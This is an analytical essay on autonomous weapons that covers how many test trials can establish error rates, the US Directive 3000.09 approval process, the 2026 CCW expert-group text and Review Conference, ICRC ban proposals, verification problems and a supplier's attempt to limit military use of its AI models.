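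The survey is only indirect evidence, because post-traumatic stress and moral injury only partly overlap. Someone can feel deep guilt without having flashbacks, and long shifts can cause distress unrelated to conscience. Some former operators have spoken of lasting guilt, while others, such as the drone pilot Heller quotes, seem untroubled.

Moral injury harms soldiers, though, and sparing them from it is a benefit. If doctors found a cure, hardly anyone would withhold it because soldiers ought to suffer. A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a 22-year-old soldier should have nightmares so that the rest of society can feel it takes killing seriously.

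Scharre's argument is stronger if the burden makes people more reluctant to kill, because more people could die without it. This is plausible, but the survey of drone crews does not test it. Distress may also make people less reluctant to kill, as the survey of American troops in Iraq suggests.

Autonomous weapons might also leave the wrong person troubled by the deaths. The commander who sent the weapon up the mountain road may have done nothing wrong and still think about the wedding for years, while the planners who accepted about five such mistakes may never see the footage. If anyone should be troubled by those deaths, it should be the planners more than the commander. An army could at least require the planners to watch the footage before they approve the next campaign.

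## Can an autonomous weapon be tested well enough before use?

The planners in the wedding-convoy example knew that their weapon attacked civilians by mistake on one mission in 1,000. Somebody had to run thousands of trials to measure that rate. Before an army uses an autonomous weapon, lawyers need to establish that it can be used lawfully, and engineers need to show that it behaves as intended where the army will send it. The lawyers depend on the engineers because they can't tell from a contract whether a sensor distinguishes a tank from a bulldozer.

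### What a legal review checks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a legal review. Reviewers can reject a weapon outright or approve it with conditions, such as using it only at sea. Conditions matter a great deal for autonomous weapons because whether their use is lawful depends heavily on where and for how long they operate. Each attack with an approved weapon must still comply with the laws of war.

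Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, does not require publication and gives no outside body the power to check the reviews. A few dozen states at most are known to have a standing procedure. They include Australia, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The United States has required reviews since 1974, although it never joined the protocol. Several governments have described how they conduct reviews, but they rarely publish the results. The US Army has released a few reviews of simple weapons, such as one of a combat shotgun in 1997. No state appears to have published a full review of an autonomous weapon.

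*Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes how the United States reviews a weapon before use. The organisation that wants the weapon first weighs its risks against its benefits and checks the plan for using it against policy and law. Safety reviewers then examine how troops will store, transport and use it, and military lawyers review the intended purchase. The first round of safety work should finish before full engineering development begins. That timing works better for a bomb than for software that learns from examples, because nobody knows how the software will behave until engineers have trained it.

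### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that in each trial the weapon meets a vehicle it must not attack, and that it wrongly attacks with an unknown probability *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a wrongful attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate reasonably consistent with a clean record. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the army can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000 clean trials.

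One wrongful attack during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. A good weapon can fail such a test by chance. A weapon that wrongly attacks once in 100,000 encounters, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one wrongful attack in 30,000 trials.

These trials don't require any shooting. Testers can fly a drone without its warhead over ordinary traffic and record what it would have attacked. At one vehicle a minute, 30,000 encounters take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous flying.

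Whether an error rate of one in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the weapon meets civilians. If 200 drones each pass 500 civilian vehicles a day, that rate means ten wrongful attacks daily. At sea, a much less demanding test might be enough. If a civilian ship comes within range on one patrol in 1,000, and 300 trials without an error suggest that the weapon would attack such a ship less than 1% of the time, the army can expect less than one wrongful attack in 100,000 patrols. Restricting where a weapon operates can replace a lot of testing, provided the army is right about how often civilian ships come within range.

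### When a clean record proves little

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the battlefield. An army could reach 30,000 trials by filming 30 vehicles 1,000 times each. If the software's mistakes depend mainly on the type of vehicle, the army has in effect run about 30 independent trials, and the error rate could be as high as 10%.

The weather can have a similar effect. Suppose all 30,000 trials are free of errors, but only 300 took place in fog. The error rate in fog could still be almost 1%. If the army fights a campaign in which half the encounters happen in fog, the overall rate could be about 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate the test seemed to establish. Shaya's tests on radar images showed how large such differences can be.

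An enemy makes testing harder by looking for conditions in which a weapon fails. A pattern of paint that confuses the software might occur naturally once in a million encounters, so random trials would almost certainly miss it, but an enemy that discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle. Testers can hire people to attack the software in the same way, but if they find no weakness, someone else still might. Simulations can cheaply cover millions of situations and are good at exposing faults, but they include only what their designers thought to put in.

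Software updates also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. If engineers retrain the network that recognises targets, the 30,000 trials tested a program that the army no longer uses. Engineers can replay the recorded trials through the new version overnight, which will reveal many new faults. But after they have repeatedly adjusted the software to pass the same recordings, a pass is weaker evidence of how it will perform in new scenes. Parts that the update did not change, such as a separate timer that disables the weapon, may not need a full new test.

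A weapon that learns during a mission changes faster than anyone can test it. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) write that such a system almost certainly could not undergo the testing an army needs before fielding it. The ICRC thinks it may also be indiscriminate by nature. The obvious remedy is to freeze the software before each mission, collect data during it, then retrain and retest the software at base.

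### Directive 3000.09

The United States has the best-documented approval system for autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive required senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapon fell into an exempt category (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2012).

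Even officers misunderstood the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in charge of counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise every engagement, though the directive contained no such rule. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy by Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), reported that in nine years nobody had put forward a weapon that needed the directive's senior review. The armed forces may have been cautious, or the exemptions may have covered nearly everything they wanted.

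The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the approval process, but no major new limits. Experts told the magazine that the changes made a vague process one that officials could follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the risks. Both judgements can be right, because a clearer approval process helps people who want to build these weapons as well as people who want to check them.

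DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the officials who approve a weapon before development include the undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering. The Pentagon's directive calls for "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" operational tests, and it requires new tests after changes to the system. It does not set a maximum error rate or a number of trials, so the approvers have to decide whether, for example, 300 trials without an error are enough or 30,000 are needed.

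Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from fast or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Patriot would probably qualify for this exemption, despite its accidents in 2003. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, recorded in AGORA, has since required that Congress be notified of waivers.

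Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to tell reporters which weapons had been through them.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December, and Lundgren and Wood still cited the 2023 text in November.

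The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment but also requires rigorous testing. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions the system wasn't designed for, which is a demanding standard if enforced. Suppliers may not materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is mainly meant to control suppliers, but it would also stop a company from quietly replacing software that the army had tested. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review.

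Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week later that a rushed revision could weaken the safeguards. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians to get the host country to expel American forces. An average error rate would not measure that danger. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, also wants assurance about how such weapons behave. He can imagine AI choosing targets, but said people must be confident that it delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

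The Pentagon has fewer people to check its weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. Earlier that year the Pentagon had also moved to close the offices that helped commanders avoid harming civilians and learn from past strikes. But the military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, has new material on reducing civilian harm, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Gallego asked whether the group developing autonomous weapons had anyone assigned to reducing civilian harm.

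New organisations may take over some of the testing. In September 2026 Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat tests weapons in realistic conditions but exposes civilians to their mistakes, and a commander usually finds out sooner whether a drone destroyed a tank than whether one hit a farmer's lorry. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate bill would give a similar new command authority over its own operational tests, so the command that wants the weapons would help decide whether they work.

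### What better evidence would look like

Testers should not answer to the people who want the weapon, and they should keep some of their test scenes secret from its developers. They should also report results separately for each setting, so that a commander can see, for example, that 300 trials were run in fog.

Once the weapon is in service, near misses can reveal faults before anyone dies. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA in return for some protection from penalties. Armies could offer similar protection to crews who report stopping a wrong shot. If operators of a supervised weapon stop eight wrong shots in 4,000 encounters, the software's error rate is at least 0.2%. The true rate may be higher, because automation bias will cause operators to miss some mistakes.

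Investigators also need records. Stumborg and colleagues recommend keeping one log of the data, software and hardware up to delivery, and another of what the weapon sensed and did in use. They also collected 565 questions about risk, which officials could turn into contract requirements that testers can measure. Working through so many questions could become a form-filling exercise, but it is easier to hold a contractor to a measurable requirement than to a principle.

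The Pentagon already asks for part of this. Its September 2026 rules on AI-assisted programming require teams to record the models, versions and important datasets they used, and require a person to approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Recording what happens in an attack is harder, because a loitering munition destroys its own computer when it strikes. It could transmit its log beforehand, but jamming may prevent that, and a recorder that survives the explosion would add weight and cost to a cheap drone.

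A weapon should be reviewed again if it is given a new type of target, a new sensor or a retrained network, or if it will be used in a very different region. After 20 minor updates, a weapon may also behave quite differently from the one the lawyers approved, even if no single update seemed important enough to reopen the review.

### Secrecy and urgency

Armies have a good reason to keep some test results secret. If an enemy learned that a weapon fails to recognise tanks under a certain kind of netting, it could cover its own tanks with that netting. But a government could publish who tested the weapon, how many trials they ran and what standard it had to meet without revealing its weaknesses. Legislators and judges with security clearance could see the rest. Refusing to say whether a weapon has been reviewed at all is much harder to justify.

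Urgency is a more serious objection. If an army is losing soldiers every day and the new weapon would save some of them, delaying it for months of testing also causes deaths. The delay may be worse for civilians too, for example if the army would otherwise shell the same area with inaccurate artillery.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth's September 2026 memo on weapons against drones requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reusing good test results is sensible, but officials who must justify every refusal, and face no similar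 demand for approvals, have a reason to approve.

The memo also allows interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, which could let an army meet an urgent need while testing continues. It could start with ten weapons in an area without civilians, limit each to a short mission, and allow wider use only as the number of clean encounters grows. After 300 clean encounters, the army could support a claim that the error rate in that kind of area is below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%. Combat missions count towards those totals only if somebody finds out what each weapon hit, which is often impossible behind enemy lines.

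## Which rules have states agreed on or proposed?

No treaty sets a maximum error rate for autonomous weapons or forbids them to attack people. The closest governments have come to common rules is a non-binding text that the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stopped the clock on the last evening, so the text is officially dated 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended early the next morning. Delegates argued over the wording almost as if it were a treaty, because it may become the first draft of one.

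### What the experts adopted

The definition covers any combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without its operator intervening. The chair stated for the record that only capability counts. The group had considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore seems to fall under the definition even while a pilot is choosing its targets, and so does a weapon built to destroy radars, if it can kill the radar's crew.

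Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, worries in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition may now cover too much. He explains that earlier drafts included only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, meaning that the weapon needed them to work. A missile needs its launcher, for example, but can fly without data from a military weather station. In a modern network, one drone may spot a target, a distant server may confirm it, and any of several batteries may fire. If everything that can contribute to such an attack is part of an autonomous weapon, armies might have to put surveillance drones and servers through legal review. The chair, however, thought the new wording meant the same as the old.

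Most of the other provisions restate existing law. According to the chair's summary a week later, in the session transcribed by the United Nations, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, with related prohibitions. Compliance requires control and human judgement, and the text includes measures for exercising them. Other measures reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, and the last provisions cover responsibility and accountability.

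At least one provision became firmer during 2026. In the December 2025 draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews of these weapons. On the last day, Turkey's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those containing "must", but insisted that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations. Turkey also interpreted a rule on mission settings as still allowing a weapon to act by itself, including to protect itself, within limits that a person has authorised. Under that interpretation, a patrol drone could be allowed to shoot back at whoever fires on it.

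### What the negotiators cut

The table compares the final text with earlier drafts. The December entries come from the *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group, which diplomats call the GGE on LAWS. The June entry comes from a draft that Sari quotes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | International law, in particular the laws of war (December) | The laws of war only |
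| Manufacture and transfer | No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that cannot comply with the law, apart from a few for training and countermeasures (December) | No such paragraph |
| Design and development | Developers have to take the rules into account (December) | No reference to either |
| Targets | Military objects only (December) | No such limit |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" (December) | No reference |
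| Performance | Critical functions adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (June) | None of these four requirements |

Austria told the other delegations that a few of them had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. At least one of these cuts came earlier, as the limit on targets had already been removed by July. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer on 3 September and said it might return in later negotiations. Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers, including the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the intended buyer.

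The document changed most on the final day. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors, after the organisers had switched off the UN's cameras and asked campaigners to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI.

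The December draft did not contain the four performance requirements. Negotiators added them in 2026 and removed them before the talks ended. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in that paragraph as agreed concepts in the laws of war, or as having a shared interpretation. This objection is reasonable, and "explainable" is particularly hard to apply to neural networks.

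But the loss matters even to people who accept a large role for machines. Sari argues that the law can allow a weapon to perform part of the duty to verify a target. A commander can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but only the weapon can later establish that the object in front of it is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. Sari would allow this only where the operator can anticipate how the system will do the job and account afterwards for how it did, which is the condition the four requirements expressed.

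The Post's description of the human review may overstate what was lost. The December draft called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human" but had no rule that a person must check each target. Sari points out that the phrase could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry it out. He argues that the drafters cannot have intended the second meaning, because it would make all autonomous weapons unlawful and the text was written to regulate them.

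A smaller change also softened the wording. The December draft recommended that states ensure people understood a weapon's abilities and limits, through testing and training for operators and commanders. The chair explained in the United Nations transcript that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised wording covers only whether people *can* understand, which a state might satisfy with a clear manual even if nobody had read it.

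### Two years to "elaborate" an instrument

The CCW's parties met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a Review Conference, which they hold every five years. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the previous conference, in 2021. About 40 countries supported new law at the time. By September 2026, 76 countries wanted to start negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its 128 parties. That would be enough in a vote, but the CCW decides by consensus.

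In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, had approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC counted 163 states supporting it, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The number is much larger probably because the wording is looser, since an "instrument" need not be a treaty, and because countries outside the CCW also voted for it.

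Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked the Review Conference for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, formally proposed starting negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

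They did not succeed. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the conference settled on a weaker verb, reported as "elaborate" or "develop". The expert group now has two years to produce an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, so it compromised too.

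The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The mandate does go further than the outcome in 2021, when the conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion. But any party that opposes a treaty can still block one in 2028, as it could in 2026.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW by majority, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the main military powers would probably stay away. Russia says other forums would be counterproductive. Members can also leave such a treaty when they feel threatened. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have withdrawn from the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

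### The ICRC's bans and limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is weapons with unpredictable effects. The ICRC considers these unlawful already, so the ban would mainly reduce disputes about their legality. The second ban would be new law and would cover weapons that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. All other autonomous weapons could attack only targets that are military objectives by nature, and the treaty would limit where, for how long and in what situations they operate.

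The ICRC gives two reasons for protecting people in particular, besides the difficulty of telling which people are lawful targets. Police forces might start using these weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals could also acquire and modify them. The film "Slaughterbots" is based on the same fear, but it also assumes that terrorists could launch attacks on a massive scale. A treaty could reduce the number of factories making such weapons and the stocks available to steal, even though terrorists would ignore it.

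The proposal addresses legal compliance well, because it removes the cases in which an officer's judgement before launch is least reliable, but it addresses control less completely. The limit on targets would not have prevented either of the Patriot accidents in 2003, because the computer had classified both aircraft as missiles, which are military objectives by nature. Limits on area and duration would do more to keep such failures small.

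The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but not those that target military objects, only partly addresses the concern about moral agency. A warship may carry hundreds of sailors. If it is wrong for a machine to choose one soldier to kill, it is hard to see why it may choose the ship. Someone who wants a person to weigh every death would also have to ban autonomous attacks on crewed ships and tanks. The ICRC's distinction is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a sensor is less likely to mistake a fishing boat for a destroyer than a farmer for a fighter.

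### Existing law with voluntary guidance

Russia opposes new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce the humanitarian harm of war. Turkey does not want the expert group's work to become a step towards a treaty. The United States prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility on human judgement even in the non-binding text, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which few other governments supported.

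Governments can revise guidance more easily than a treaty as the technology changes, and guidance can be more specific. At an event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, UNIDIR previewed a field manual that covers realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions about each. An officer may learn more from that than from a treaty article about control "appropriate" to the context. Sari doubts that diplomats can define human control well, and would rather leave the term open than adopt a shallow definition.

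The weakness of the guidance is that each government decides what it requires. It answers the legal question only where states already agree. It leaves control to national policies such as the Pentagon's directive, which a president can order officials to rewrite in 90 days. It does not answer the moral question, and negotiators dropped even a bare reference to ethics on the last night in Geneva. Human Rights Watch objects that voluntary measures would also make it easier for these weapons to spread. That is possible, but the lack of agreed rules does not seem to have slowed their spread.

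### Scharre's options

Scharre ends *Army of None* by weighing several kinds of agreement. He studied past attempts to control weapons and concluded that success depends mostly on how horrible people think the weapon is, how useful armies think it is, and how many countries have to cooperate. Clear rules also help. The ban on using poison gas was simple, while rules about when submarines or bombers could attack tended to collapse once a war began.

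A ban on all fully autonomous weapons does badly by these standards. The weapons may be very useful, many countries can build them, and an advanced homing missile is hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon. Such a ban would come closest to satisfying people who think a machine must never choose whom to kill. But a government that expected its enemies to cheat would have a strong reason to cheat too.

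A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is more promising, because armies would give up less and the public finds these weapons more repellent. Scharre and the ICRC take similar positions on this, although their reasoning differs. The case for such a ban has weakened somewhat since Scharre's 2018 book, because small drones are now used to attack individual soldiers in Ukraine, and jamming gives both armies a reason to let the drones complete those attacks without an operator.

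He also considers "rules of the road" for machines that meet in peacetime or in a crisis. Two navies might agree that their robotic vessels will not fire first and will respond only briefly if fired upon. Such an agreement would address the danger of an accidental war, and rivals have an interest in keeping it even when they distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Rules of this kind would not protect civilians in a city or address the moral question.

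Scharre's last option is a general principle about the role of human judgement in war. He often asks what people should do in war if machines could do everything, because the answer would not become outdated as technology improves. The September text contains a principle of this kind. Governments can interpret it very differently, which made it easier to agree on than a ban but also means that it constrains them little.

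### Could anyone check?

A drone that waits for a human to approve its target and one that attacks by itself may have the same body, camera and computer, and differ by only a few lines of code. Counting drones, as inspectors count missile silos, would not reveal which ones can attack without a human. Even if inspectors examined a drone and found that it needed approval, its owner could install another program the next day.

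The new definition makes this problem harder to avoid. If "capable" refers to a weapon's current software, an update can move the weapon into or out of the category. If it includes what the weapon could do after an update, the definition covers almost every armed drone with a camera and a decent processor.

Physical evidence can sometimes help show whether a person could have been controlling a drone. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia concluded that nobody could have been controlling the Russian drones, partly because the drones had no antenna for reaching an operator. A treaty could require every armed drone to have a working radio link, which inspectors could look for. But finding an antenna wouldn't show that anyone had used it, and an army facing heavy jamming would resist the requirement.

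Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, suggested another method in 2013. An army would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack, calculate a short code from the recording, and deposit the code with an international body. Any later change to the recording would produce a different code. If someone alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the army could release that recording without revealing the others, and the code would prove that nobody had edited it since the deposit.

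This would show if someone had altered the evidence afterwards, but it would not expose a recording that was false from the start or an attack that the army never recorded. It would also show only that a person pressed a button, so an operator who approves every target after two seconds would pass. Governments may refuse to cooperate even this far. Turkey put on record its view that the September text does not require states to share source code or training data.

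Limiting autonomous weapons to attacking tanks and warships would still be hard to verify. If a drone destroyed a bus carrying soldiers, for example, outsiders would have to find out whether a pilot chose the bus, because the attack may be lawful if one did. Rules that apply to all drones, whoever chooses the target, are easier to check. For instance, inspectors could estimate how long a drone can search by measuring its battery.

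Some arms agreements work without inspections. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has none, and armies have largely kept to it, though they did not much want those weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might also hold without inspections if armies could get the same result another way, such as with remotely piloted drones whose links the enemy cannot easily jam. Rules for autonomous missile defence hardly need inspections, since the systems are in the open and few governments want to ban them.

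### Limits outside treaties

A company that supplies the software can also try to set limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

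The judges in the appeals case accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier would need that ability to enforce a limit after delivery. A company can still refuse to sell, but an army can usually find another supplier, and nobody elected the company to decide what soldiers may do. Its refusal is more useful as a warning about reliability from people who know the product than as a substitute for law.

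Rival governments can also reach an understanding without a treaty. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. "Involved" could mean approving each target or switching on a weapon that then runs for a week, so both countries could comply and still have very different weapons.
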